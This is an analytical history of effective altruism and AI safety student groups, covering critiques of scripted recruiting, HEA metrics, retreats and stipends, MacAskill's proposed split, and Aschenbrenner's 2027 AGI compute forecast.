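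People who choose research over recruiting because time seems short may still do some field-building. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that direct work aimed at an early arrival of AGI also builds a research community, which can move on to other problems if AGI comes later. One former organizer later regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club at college, and thought their direct work had done significantly more good. That is only one person's judgement, but few people can make the comparison.

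### Whether a student club was the right model

By spring 2022, many organizers were thinking about turning their whole effective altruism groups towards AI safety. One critic thought this was a mistake no matter how soon AGI might arrive. The critic argued that it is hard to keep a community going around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members will be able to get jobs. The critic based this estimate on recent hiring for technical researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, where about 100 people had applied for every place.

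The critic wanted the organizers who cared most about AI safety to leave their groups and work on recruiting and training. Student clubs, the critic argued, spend a lot of time on activities that don't make anyone better at research. The Cambridge course and some workshops shared between universities could do most of what a good club does and take far less of the organizers' time. The critic admitted that this would probably leave fewer jobs for organizers.

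An organizer from Georgia Tech replied that the two employers had listed almost no firm requirements in their job adverts, so it was no surprise that they had many unqualified applicants. The organizer thought a better comparison was with ordinary AI clubs, which do well at many universities even though good AI jobs are hard to get, but agreed that an effective altruism group shouldn't focus entirely on AI safety or suggest to members that they should only want jobs in it. Another commenter defended the vague adverts, arguing that strict requirements could put off talented people, and could think of three leaders in AI safety who had never started or never finished an undergraduate degree.

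The 1% estimate looks too low. It comes from the odds in a few hiring rounds, and a person can apply for many jobs. About 31% of participants in the 2022 Cambridge course had also moved into AI safety work by 2024. EA Cambridge had selected them, so a student club would surely do worse, but its rate would have to be about 30 times lower to match the critic's estimate. The practical advice has held up better. By 2024 organizers generally preferred to send members to outside programmes for research training.

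### Scripts, databases and persuasion

This critic wanted organizers to act more like recruiters, but other students had been put off because effective altruism groups already did. On 12 May 2022 Theo Hawking published *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* on the EA Forum, objecting to conversion as a goal. The post was widely read, with 595 points and 132 comments listed on the forum's page on *Criticism of the effective altruism community*. It is about effective altruism groups in general, not AGI dates, and Hawking doesn't claim that organizers' timelines were too short or that groups were pushing students to believe in them.

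Hawking found it disturbing that organizers introduced people to effective altruism by reading from prepared scripts. They also recorded details of conversations with students, without asking, in the kind of database sales teams use to track customers. A friend of Hawking's said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to win him over with somebody else's script. Hawking stressed that many organizers didn't seem to find this strange.

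Some commenters didn't find it strange either. One had taught student organizers and run recruitment for a sorority, and said that scripted meetings and membership databases, such as the sorority's "Potential New Member Sheet", were standard in both. Another had thought Hawking meant scripts for one-to-one conversations, and saw nothing wrong with a standard introductory talk as long as the organizers made clear that they belonged to a global movement. Hawking's critics are more convincing about talks, which students expect to be prepared, than about private conversations. Students don't expect notes on a friendly walk to go into a database, though asking them first would remove most of the problem. The sorority recruiter later worked with a different group on sensitive topics, where the organizers did ask first.

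Hawking also complained more broadly that many organizers wanted to persuade students when they should have been explaining things to them. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Hawking wanted groups to give students useful tools and let them work out for themselves how to do good.

A sympathetic commenter disagreed with this distinction, arguing that if you believe something terrible may happen and people can help prevent it, it would be odd to explain the argument and then add that nobody needs to change their mind. In the commenter's view, curious people may not object to open persuasion if the persuader can answer their questions. I think this is right about persuasion in general, but the organizer in Hawking's example wanted a method that worked on students, which is different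 from having a good argument.

### Counting highly engaged EAs

Hawking thought that a badly chosen target explained much of this behaviour. Student groups often measured their success by how many highly engaged EAs (HEAs) they produced, meaning people who had made effective altruism central to their career or giving. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people aim for it. The movement's leaders may have wanted a larger community that also reasoned and worked together well, but a second-year student running a group would hear only that there should be more HEAs by the end of the year.

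Counting HEAs also leaves out people whom effective altruism influenced but who never joined a group. One of Hawking's friends went to an introductory talk but didn't get involved, because the movement seemed too all-consuming to join only partly. She now has one of the careers it recommends most highly, and when she faces a big ethical question, she still asks herself what an effective altruist would do. Several commenters regarded her as a success, but a group counting HEAs would record her as someone who came once and left.

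Hawking made a partial exception for AI safety, since one person doing the work may be worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who only think it is important. A commenter replied that bad introductions could be especially harmful in AI safety, because a newcomer who immediately spots a hole in the argument may be the sort of person who would be good at alignment research. Hawking also warned against making friendship or respect depend on agreement, because some students would then say "AI safety seems like a big deal" to belong.

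The most substantial reply came from James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, which supplied student groups with a ready-made introductory talk. He agreed with Hawking's advice but doubted the explanation. Most organizers, he said, had only a few hours a week for their groups, and the groups were too small and chaotic to be good at optimizing for anything. Organizers talked to people who already agreed because that was easier. If James was right, dropping the HEA count would change little, and groups would need more time and support to deal with sceptics properly.

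Another commenter had spoken to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Penn and Columbia, and found that they cared more about members' research, jobs and projects than about engagement alone. The commenter added that the organizers might talk differently to other people. Hawking didn't show that the count was driving organizers' behaviour, but the two replies don't rule out that it did harm.

### Alice, Bob and the people who leave

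Hawking imagined two students at the first session of an introductory fellowship. Alice has met plenty of people with strange, ambitious ideas, and she knows that losing an argument to someone with a script doesn't make an undergraduate wrong. She questions some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her, don't really answer, and keep building on them. Bob has come to university without much direction and would like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him and he wants them to be true, but he wouldn't know how to tell if they weren't.

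An organizer who needs more highly engaged effective altruists will find it more rewarding to talk to Bob. Hawking feared that groups would keep losing people like Alice and that the movement would gradually become worse at noticing its own mistakes. This would be particularly harmful because effective altruism leaders had ranked the ability to work out what matters most above technical AI expertise among the skills they needed, though one commenter pointed out that this ranking was nearly three years old.

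Another commenter called the two characters "the merest speculation" and said that anyone could invent a Cindy and a Dennis, where the independent thinker joins and the aimless one goes to another society's table. The criticism is fair in Bob's case, since he doesn't correspond to anyone in the post, but there is more evidence for Alice. One of Hawking's friends took the introductory fellowship, was encouraged to criticize the arguments in the first session, and said that the organizers never came back to his objections.

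His is the only account in the post of what a fellowship was like. Of the other three friends, one went to a single talk, one had apparently never been to an event, and one was interested but had never heard of any events near her. Hawking had been put off at university partly by the offer of a walk with a committee member, and partly by strangers who said that effective altruism was a way to trick people into giving up future income. These cases show that groups were losing able people, but not that those who stayed reasoned less well.

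The cult comparison is also weak evidence that the new methods were to blame. The founder of Yale's group had often met similar suspicion in 2014, when he wrote all his own publicity and had no connection with the wider movement. He blamed the requests for large donations. At a Cambridge fair for new students, which some 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, Bernardi and others overheard about ten groups of three people calling effective altruism a cult. He thought the problem was growing as more people heard of the movement. He had become more comfortable building groups around a particular cause, which people could join without taking on an identity.

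Hawking's claim that the filtering would compound holds only if each set of organizers is worse than the last at keeping people like Alice. If equal numbers of Alices and Bobs turn up, and a group keeps 30% of the Alices and 40% of the Bobs, Bobs will make up 57% of those who stay. If the next year's newcomers are also evenly split and the group treats them the same way, the share will be 57% again. If the ratio of Bobs to Alices instead grows by the same factor each time, Bobs will make up 70% of the third set of recruits and 81% of the fifth.

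Hawking did give a reason to expect this, saying that new organizers tend to copy the methods that won them over. A commenter suggested that another reason may be that organizers sincerely look for people who reason well but judge this by whether they hear arguments they already agree with, and so choose people who defer to them. The Yale founder, who had seen discussions of more than 100 job and grant candidates, said the main concern was usually how they thought. Asked whether this was equally true of community builders, he accepted that friendliness could sometimes matter more.

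Better evidence would have to include the people who left. Hawking suggested offering them pizza in exchange for feedback, and a commenter said that the research organization Rethink Priorities was working on how people see effective altruism. Hawking also remarked that a movement driving away good critics might look much like the existing one, which is hard to assess without such data. That possibility is a good reason to investigate, but it also means that the movement's appearance in 2022 was no evidence that it was driving good critics away.

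Nine days after Hawking's post, *EA culture is special we should proceed with intentionality* made a similar complaint, warning that generous funding for community building could change the kind of people the movement attracted. An organizer at Columbia resigned over related worries in 2023. More recently, *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA* argues that the movement's shared conclusions come increasingly from selection, incentives and the way organizers build communities, and less from open inquiry.

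AGI timelines came up only in the comments on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. One commenter argued that fast growth still does a lot of good, especially if AGI is coming soon, and that a group worried about losing the best people could choose a better target, such as doubling the number of top AI safety researchers every 18 months instead of doubling the number of HEAs every 12. Over three years, that would produce four times as many top researchers, compared with eight times as many HEAs, who might include few top researchers or none. But short timelines also make it harder to be patient with Alice. An organizer who expects AGI in five years has a reason to talk to Bob instead if Alice needs two years to make up her mind and four more to train.

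## The Columbia resignation and the dispute over student beliefs, 2023

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Dave Banerjee (2023) explained on the EA Forum why he had resigned as president of Columbia's effective altruism group and stepped away from the movement. Fifteen months earlier, Hawking had invented a student who found the arguments amazing and had no way to test them, and Banerjee described himself in much the same way. He knew Columbia best, and otherwise relied on conversations with organizers at selective American universities. He also warned that the post had come out more aggressive than he intended, because he felt disillusioned and betrayed.

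In his first year at Columbia, Banerjee heard rumours that the group was a cult. But a friend taking its introductory fellowship told him every week what he had learned, and Banerjee was fascinated. He took the fellowship that spring and loved it. When he asked how to get more involved, the organizers told him about an EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people who build the longtermist community. (Longtermists think that improving the distant future is one of the most important things people can do now.) He got into both and was in California three months after joining.

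He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference and felt welcome. He felt lost at the retreat, where people kept bringing up ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". He knew that no single conversation should change his mind very much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home calling himself a longtermist who put AI safety first. He became president of the Columbia group soon afterwards and served for a year. By his account, he decided that he had been "duped" only after several months and a second reading of critics including Hawking.

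### How Banerjee thought groups produced agreement

Every highly engaged effective altruist Banerjee knew had settled on AI safety as the most pressing problem, except those who had already cared deeply about animals or had a strong background in biology. He doubted that many of them had carefully compared it with other problems, but he could forgive that because the comparison is very hard and everyone has to rely on others' judgement for much of it. It bothered him more that the movement told its members to work out their own priorities, and that few would have dared to admit they hadn't.

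He first blamed the fellowship, which at Columbia lasted eight weeks and covered topics in nearly the same order as the one at Williams College. In his deliberately exaggerated summary, the first three weeks are about doing good cheaply and caring about animals. In week four, students hear that the world might end and that they should take this more seriously than anything discussed so far. Week five is about future generations and week six is about AI. In week seven, the facilitator asks what students think, then lectures anyone who criticizes effective altruism. In week eight, the facilitator tells them to go to conferences and retreats.

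Some students are drawn in by global health or animal welfare but don't accept the material in the middle weeks. Banerjee thought they might wrongly conclude there was no place for them and leave. The people who stay shape the group that next year's students join, so he expected the group's most engaged members to end up with views strikingly similar to those of the people who compiled the Centre for Effective Altruism's handbook and AGISF.

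He thought retreats made this worse because few people want to contradict the organizers in an unfamiliar place full of strangers. Participants hear arguments for AI safety for five days, and anyone who left to read the counterarguments would miss the conversations they came for, so participants have to trust the people around them. Anyone who checks the claims later starts out too confident in them, because smart people at the retreat seemed so sure.

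At the retreat and later events, people rewarded Banerjee socially for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety. When he stopped saying it, he had to explain why he disagreed, though nobody had asked him to justify the original view. He wished experienced members would ask newcomers why they took AI safety seriously. He thought they tended instead to get excited and start planning the newcomers' careers.

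Finally, he complained that he had received what he called an outrageous amount of money for running a student club, and he didn't think it had made him take the job more seriously.

### A discussion group of five students

Banerjee's most specific evidence comes from a fellowship group he facilitated. In the final week he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health, and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI. Banerjee pushed them to apply for conferences, workshops run by the Global Challenges Project, and the group's more advanced fellowships. He didn't follow up with the other three.

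One commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* objected that two out of five is not very strong evidence of groupthink. It is hardly evidence at all, because by the usual statistical standard it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Banerjee describes asking the students only in the last week, so his account doesn't show whether the two had changed their minds or had been worried about AI all along. The other three took the same course with the same facilitator and chose something else.

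His decision about whom to follow up is more revealing. Suppose a group runs ten cohorts like this one, and 20 students choose AI safety while 30 choose other causes. If 60% of those who chose AI safety stay involved because organizers keep inviting them to events, and 10% of the others stay without those invitations, the group keeps 12 people who favour AI safety and three who don't. Four-fifths of its members then favour AI safety, although nobody has changed their mind since the course ended. If everyone had been equally likely to stay, facilitators would have had to convert 20 of the 30 to reach the same proportion.

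Banerjee partly accepted this explanation. He said that he probably overestimated how much facilitators influence students, and that people become highly engaged mainly because their view of the world already fits. His own experience supports this. He ran a retreat for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and by his own account failed to convince any of them to take effective altruism seriously. He was disappointed, though he knew that convincing them wasn't supposed to be the goal. But selection can't fully explain his own case, because he says he changed his mind over a few days in California.

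The two problems need different remedies. If facilitators are too persuasive, they should teach the objections better. If the group mainly loses people who disagree, improving the week-six discussion will do little for the three students nobody contacted in week nine. Writing to them would take an organizer perhaps ten minutes. A group could find out which problem it had by asking students for their priorities before the first session, after the last one and a year later, as long as it included those who had left.

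Other commenters' experiences varied. One had helped restart a university group but left because the other members were unwilling to engage with criticism of AI safety. This commenter felt quite certain of getting funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism by pretending to prioritize AI, but wouldn't do it. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems. That group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody, and helped members with projects such as a cheap air purifier. Because it lacked most of the practices Banerjee had criticized, its experience is weak evidence against his criticism, though the group is quite a good model for anyone who agrees with him. Another commenter suggested the title "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" for his post.

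### Whether students need a background in AI

Banerjee thought something had probably gone wrong if a person with no background in AI finished an introductory fellowship believing that AI safety was the most important issue. He added that the same was true of any cause outside the mainstream, because a mainstream cause starts with a higher probability of being important.

A commenter asked whether people also needed a background in climate science before making climate change their top priority. Most students have no expertise in any major world problem, so under this rule they could hardly have a top priority. The commenter also thought that favouring mainstream causes just meant deferring to wider society, which doesn't choose its causes very reliably either. Another commenter pointed out that courses such as AGISF are detached enough from the technical details that people can take them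 without having studied AI.

These objections defeat the rule, but Banerjee could still have been right about his two students. Anyone can follow the argument that it is hard to specify exactly what a machine should do, but judging how fast algorithms are improving, the assumption that most affected Cotra's forecast, is much harder without a background in AI. Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a good estimate, though, since Cotra had studied the question at length and still chose a rate that later looked much too slow.

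Commenters proposed better tests. One suggested checking whether students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they had heard. Another wanted groups to routinely ask for the strongest counterargument to whatever someone had just claimed. Banerjee doesn't report trying either test with the two who chose AI safety. One commenter had tried the second on a few people working in AI and longtermism, and none could say much about the best arguments against longtermism. The commenter thought this might be excusable because most people would also struggle to argue against gravity, although longtermism, unlike gravity, is disputed.

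Several people thought that Banerjee expected too much of undergraduates. They argued that students new to the subject aren't well placed to do original work on which cause matters most, and should instead read and judge other people's arguments. One had attended seminars of this kind at Ivy League universities and seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation. This commenter also pointed out that judging an argument and deferring to it can look quite similar to an observer, particularly if the student ends up agreeing.

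Commenters also disagreed about whether agreement went unquestioned. Some remembered senior people in the movement pressing them hard about why they worried about AI. Others suggested that this depended on who was asking. Fellow students and group leaders would let a casual remark about AI risk pass but challenge an unusual opinion, while senior people in San Francisco wanted reasons for both. If so, a new student would meet the less demanding standard first. One commenter recalled a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe that AI safety was the top cause but, when asked what they actually thought, named mental health.

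A more basic objection was that AI should dominate the movement if working on it does the most good. Someone replied that the complaint was about groups presenting themselves as a place to explore an open question and then steering students towards approved answers, which would be misleading even if the answers were correct. Banerjee accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem of our time, but said he would prefer a smaller group that reasoned well to a larger supply of AI safety researchers. But one commenter suspected that some people come to take these ideas seriously through social pressure, never think them through, and do valuable work anyway. The commenter called this messy and didn't straightforwardly endorse it, but wasn't convinced that sound reasoning should always take priority when it conflicts with impact.

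### The arguments over pay and retreats

Banerjee never said how much he earned, but a commenter posted the rates for Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship, the main source of such funding. Starting rates for undergraduates in the United States were $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and part-time organizers received a proportional amount. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. If a full-time year means 2,000 hours, the rates come to $22.50 to $40 an hour, or about $17,500 to $31,000 a year for someone working 15 hours every week. A former student at Haverford College in Pennsylvania remembered campus jobs paying $9 to $10 an hour. Banerjee suggested paying only organizers who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

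He argued mainly that the payments were wasteful and would look terrible in the campus newspaper. A commenter raised the more worrying possibility that the money could change what organizers believe. An organizer who expects more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting effective altruism in general has a reason to emphasize AI. Because most people dislike arguing for something they don't believe, the organizer may gradually come to believe the argument without noticing why. The bias could spread if many paid organizers later get jobs in the movement. This is psychologically plausible, but the commenter offered no evidence that it had happened, and Banerjee had begun to prioritize AI safety before he became president.

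Some organizers defended the payments. One had felt guilty about spending time on the group until the funding came, and then at least doubled their hours. Banerjee had said most organizers came from wealthy backgrounds, which would make this sort of effect less common, though neither Banerjee nor the organizer had data. Both wanted to see the results of a survey that the funder was giving to departing organizers.

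Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), responded to Banerjee's claims about retreats. She argued that retreats give people time they rarely set aside in ordinary life to think about big ideas and whether to change what they do, and let them meet others who have made that change. She rejected his claim that retreats work mainly by disabling people's "epistemic immune system", but agreed that they vary a lot and strongly favoured participants having other communities to go back to. She had found her own first retreats intense and often felt that she didn't belong, but still considered them hugely valuable. She also apologized to Banerjee, who had attended a CEA event.

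McCurdy's advice about other communities partly solves the problem, because friends at home can raise objections that nobody raised at the retreat. It helps less if the participant returns to a student group whose leaders were also there. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, said its staff deliberately created the same intense atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds, but used it only to teach ways of thinking. Many of the staff cared deeply about risks to humanity's survival, but the commenter never heard them discuss how participants should apply what they learned to AI safety. The commenter became more sceptical of the whole system of university recruitment after hearing that other organizers used this atmosphere to promote a particular cause.

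### MacAskill on urgency and dissent

The most prominent reply came from William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism. He had also felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that his views would have been very different in another social environment. He thought it was very hard for one group to seek the truth and change the world at the same time. He wrote that a person who thinks the end of the world is imminent will see someone who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful", for spreading misinformation.

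This is the thread's clearest link between short timelines and pressure on students. Banerjee objected to the way students came to care about AI safety, and his objections would apply equally to a group that expected AGI in 2090. Elsewhere in the comments, one person listed the claim that AGI is likely within a decade among several "shoddy" ideas that effective altruists accept too easily, and another was 95% confident that there would be no human-like AI agents by 2032. Neither said that organizers who expected AGI soon had treated students any worse.

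MacAskill's reasoning is psychologically plausible. Suppose a student wants to spend three months comparing causes before committing to one. That is less than 1% of the time available for useful work if AGI is 40 years away, but an eighth of it if AGI is two years away. An organizer with short timelines will see the same doubts as taking up a much larger share of the time left, and may start to resent them.

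But a belief that time is short doesn't by itself make dissent useless. An organizer who puts a 30% chance on AGI within ten years thinks it will probably take longer, and needs people who can say what to do in that case. Even someone who is almost certain about the date could be wrong about which work would help, and would have very little time to correct the mistake. MacAskill himself observed that people who were really worried about transformative AI in the next decade usually still gave significant support to other causes. Short timelines therefore don't have to make people intolerant, and he gave no example of an organizer who had become intolerant because of them.

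His second explanation was simpler and close to Hawking's. Organizers want their groups to succeed, and they can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. This would put pressure on students even if nobody in the group had an opinion about when AGI would arrive. MacAskill also thought that leading researchers were often much less certain than the general mood suggested. Most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre he helped to found, were sceptical that AI posed an existential risk. Students who met only keen organizers would have had little chance to learn this.

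### The proposal for a separate AI safety movement

MacAskill's best guess at a solution was to give AI safety its own movement. Global health and farm animal welfare had movements outside effective altruism, while AI safety had grown up mostly inside it. He worried that AI safety would end up "eating" effective altruism. He wanted far more resources for AI safety but thought that outcome would still be a major loss, because AI progress might slow down, the problem might stop being neglected, or the case for AI safety might turn out to be wrong in important ways, and because there were other good things to do.

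The former rationality workshop worker strongly disagreed, and had come to prioritize AI safety because of effective altruism's principles. This commenter thought it would betray those principles to push people out for conclusions they had reached by applying them, and that the movement should be proud of noticing AI risk early. The commenter believed effective altruism could avoid being taken over by AI safety if it invested more in its own basic ideas. The commenter was happy for people who didn't share those ideas to build an AI safety movement elsewhere, but opposed diverting effective altruism's money and time to it.

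Another commenter replied that a split might damage the diversity of opinion that Banerjee wanted to protect. People who cared about AI and people who cared about malaria still met at the same conferences, and separate events could end that. Someone else expected a decent proportion of AI safety people to keep attending effective altruism conferences. Another wondered why AI safety needed to be a movement at all, since most people in global health work in an ordinary profession and don't seem to need one.

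A split would at least make recruitment more honest, because students would know what the AI safety group was for when they joined, and organizers wouldn't have to pretend to be equally pleased with whatever students concluded. A split would do less to improve the reasoning inside that group, because anyone unconvinced of the risk would have even less reason to stay. The effective altruism group could also suffer, because the organizers most interested in AI might leave.

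*Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you*, a guide for organizers ("AIS" is short for AI safety), advises caution about generalizing from the first separate groups. The successful ones were about a year old and at top universities, and had unusually talented organizers and a lot of support. Effective altruism groups had lasted much longer. The guide also describes how one type of group can crowd out another. Effective altruism groups replaced almost all the separate student groups for 80,000 Hours, the movement's career advice organization, and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

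That autumn, Barnes (2023) asked in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* whether the effective altruism community should keep growing the AI safety field or become distinct from it. He called his thoughts rough speculation and asked for more public discussion.

### Flawed arguments in AI safety outreach

AI safety organizers were already discussing similar faults in their own work. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* appeared on 21 August 2023, less than three weeks after Banerjee's post, and mentions it, but the first draft dates from the previous December. It covers student groups, retreats and workshops that recruit people directly into AI safety, so a separate movement would inherit the problems it describes.

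The author thought organizers had an incentive to care more about getting people to contribute than about making sound arguments. Many organizers weren't experts in AI, and some newcomers might believe in the risk without really knowing why. An organizer might say that a certain percentage of researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, but leave out how widely experts disagree. Or they might claim that AI systems will inevitably seek power and resources, a premise that needs much more support. In a course based on AGISF, participants might skim the readings, notice they were confused, and still believe the conclusions.

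Most of the remedies take little effort. Organizers can have people read during the meeting, which campus organizers later recommended strongly. They can open a discussion by asking someone to summarize the argument, check that participants can argue both for and against it, and invite disagreement without treating every idea as equally good. The author also advised against conversations meant to persuade people, and wanted that effort to go into helping people who were already motivated. This makes recruitment less pushy, but it also gives organizers less contact with sceptical students, so the group may become just as uniform as Banerjee's even without persuading anyone.

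Thomas Kwa commented that the author had missed one of the best ideas, which was for organizers to understand the arguments themselves and use only correct ones. He suggested writing an argument out in detail and examining it sceptically, or asking someone who knows machine learning whether current systems have a property the argument assumes. The author added this to the post. Kwa's advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because organizers often don't do technical research, but an afternoon with a knowledgeable friend could keep a bad argument out of introductory talks for years.

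The author recommended newer arguments about AI systems built on large language models, and suggested that a recent overview of catastrophic risks was better grounded than *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. One reader thought *Superintelligence* was obviously more rigorous. Kwa also warned that being recent doesn't make an argument correct.

Another reader defended quoting the alarming surveys. The reader argued that if 10% of researchers think AI might cause human extinction, the other 90% are not a reason to dismiss them, because even a 1% risk would be worth a lot of effort to reduce. That is a good reason to work on the problem, but not to leave out the disagreement. A student choosing between AI safety and medicine would want to know whether the risk was closer to 1% or 50%, and where the number came from.

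The author also considered why these concerns might matter less than they seem. People may be able to do useful work without understanding in detail why AI safety is important, just as a good nurse doesn't need a theory of public health. Those who insist on understanding everything may end up confused and do nothing. Organizers might have better uses for their time, and the reasoning in their groups might already be good enough. Because researchers disagree about so much, apparently bad reasoning may only reflect different starting assumptions.

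The first point is more convincing for some jobs than for others. An engineer on a well-run research team can rely on colleagues to choose sensible projects, but someone starting a research project or an AI safety group has to choose for themselves. Student groups try to produce people who will start such projects and groups. The author quoted the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's warning that incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs, which lead to useless solutions.

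*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* doesn't discuss when AGI will arrive either, though its examples could easily have included timelines. A facilitator who gives a survey's median arrival date without the spread is making the same mistake that the author describes in discussing risk.

### What the Centre for Effective Altruism changed

McCurdy told Banerjee that her team had been tracking these problems and that others shared his concerns. She said that about the most common reason the team refused to support a group was that its organizers agreed with the ideas but didn't understand the important arguments around them. Interviewers tested applicants' understanding by raising several counterarguments. The team sometimes accepted people who didn't understand an important argument, since students are there to learn, but it wanted them to know what they didn't understand.

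CEA's review of its work that summer, published at the end of September 2023, gives a similar account. CEA received 147 applications for its two organizer programmes and accepted 111 people. It rejected most of the others because it thought they weren't yet able or comfortable enough to discuss complicated ideas. But CEA attributed the higher bar for admission to a fall in funding. Better screening could have helped with the problem Banerjee described, but CEA would apparently have accepted more of these applicants with more money.

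A new organizer complained in the comments on Banerjee's post that the introductory curriculum spent three weeks on existential risk and longtermism, and proposed a six-week course with two optional extra weeks. A more experienced organizer thought it was more honest to keep the material, because students would find AI jobs throughout the movement's careers pages anyway, but had made the AI career readings optional. Someone from the Centre's online courses promised to consider adding survey data on what members actually believe and a discussion of groupthink, but guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treated one another, which changing the reading list wouldn't fix.

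Stipends changed the most. In autumn 2022, according to the Centre's own review, 104 of the 112 people in its programme for new groups received one. A year later, 36 of 43 did. McCurdy said in August 2023 that organizers now had to ask for stipends, which had previously been the default, and that the Centre might stop offering them. The Centre also considered paying only those in need, as Banerjee had suggested. In late 2023 it suspended guaranteed stipends for organizers of new groups. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) explained that the money could do more good elsewhere. The Centre continued to pay for groups' snacks, banners and books.

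This decision did little about the payments Banerjee had complained of. His proposals were about Open Philanthropy's fellowship, which McCurdy said the Centre had no part in running. The Centre also didn't claim that stipends had distorted anyone's beliefs, so the change is weak evidence that Banerjee's post persuaded the Centre.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did something close to what MacAskill had recommended on separating effective altruism from AI safety. It had tried supporting AI safety groups in response to demand, and after some promising early results it moved that work into Kairos. CEA described the move as part of its effort to stay focused on groups built around effective altruism's principles.

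The Centre kept running retreats. In January 2024 it brought together 37 organizers for three days, and that August it held a retreat for organizers at its American pilot universities, who gave it 9.5 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. The CEA Groups Team later announced that it would skip its usual winter retreat to concentrate on mentoring, though it still thought such events were relatively valuable. Retreats for organizers, who had presumably heard the main arguments already, are less worrying than a retreat for someone three months into the movement. The high rating still doesn't answer Banerjee's objection, because a participant who has just adopted a new view of the world among friendly and impressive people will probably recommend the experience, and Banerjee took several months to start having doubts about his.

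## Situational Awareness enters the reading lists, 2024 to 2025

The forecast that AGISF assigned in its early years put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". The series runs to 165 pages, but he meant each essay to stand on its own, so a course could easily assign one or two.

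Aschenbrenner started at Columbia at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He worked for the Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and then spent about a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak.

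Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. By March 2026 it was a multibillion-dollar hedge fund with large investments in power generation, Fortune (2026) reported. He therefore gains if investors come to share his expectations, though investing on the basis of those expectations also suggests that he believes them. Readers can assess the forecast without judging his motives, because most of his numbers come from public estimates and the calculations are short.

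### Counting to 2027

In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He counts how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute separate them, estimates how many more OOMs developers will add by the end of 2027, and asks what another jump of that size would produce. One OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is roughly a factor of three.

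Aschenbrenner starts with physical compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase he counts as 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). This was faster than the long-run trend of half an OOM a year because OpenAI had moved quickly from a small experiment with GPT-2 to a whole data centre for GPT-3, a step nobody could repeat. For the years after GPT-4, he uses the long-run trend. He thinks 2 more OOMs are very likely by the end of 2027, and 3 are plausible if someone builds a computing cluster for $100 billion or more.

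Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because the leading companies have stopped publishing their improvements. For image recognition, the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI found a similar but less certain rate for language models. Aschenbrenner also looks at prices. About a year after the original GPT-4 came out, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was nearly as good and cost 57 to 85 times less to use. He acknowledges that prices are only a rough guide to training efficiency, since some improvements make a finished model cheaper to run but not cheaper to train.

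Half an order of magnitude a year is an improvement of about 216%, close to the later estimate of about 200% and far above Cotra's 30%.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at half an OOM a year each | Aschenbrenner's estimate to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
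| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The growth rates in *Situational Awareness* imply a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute over four years, but its headline figure is 100,000-fold. Most of the difference arises because the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is nearly five years. The extra order of magnitude matters because the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took at least 4.5, so five would be enough for another jump of the same size, but four would fall slightly short.

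### From chatbot to coworker

Aschenbrenner leaves the third source of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the total. Unhobbling means removing obvious limits that keep people from using abilities a model already has. For example, early users made language models answer maths problems immediately. Letting a model write out its steps improved the results as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. METR found that the same GPT-4 base model completed 5% of a set of long tasks in its raw form, 20% after the training OpenAI had given it by release, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

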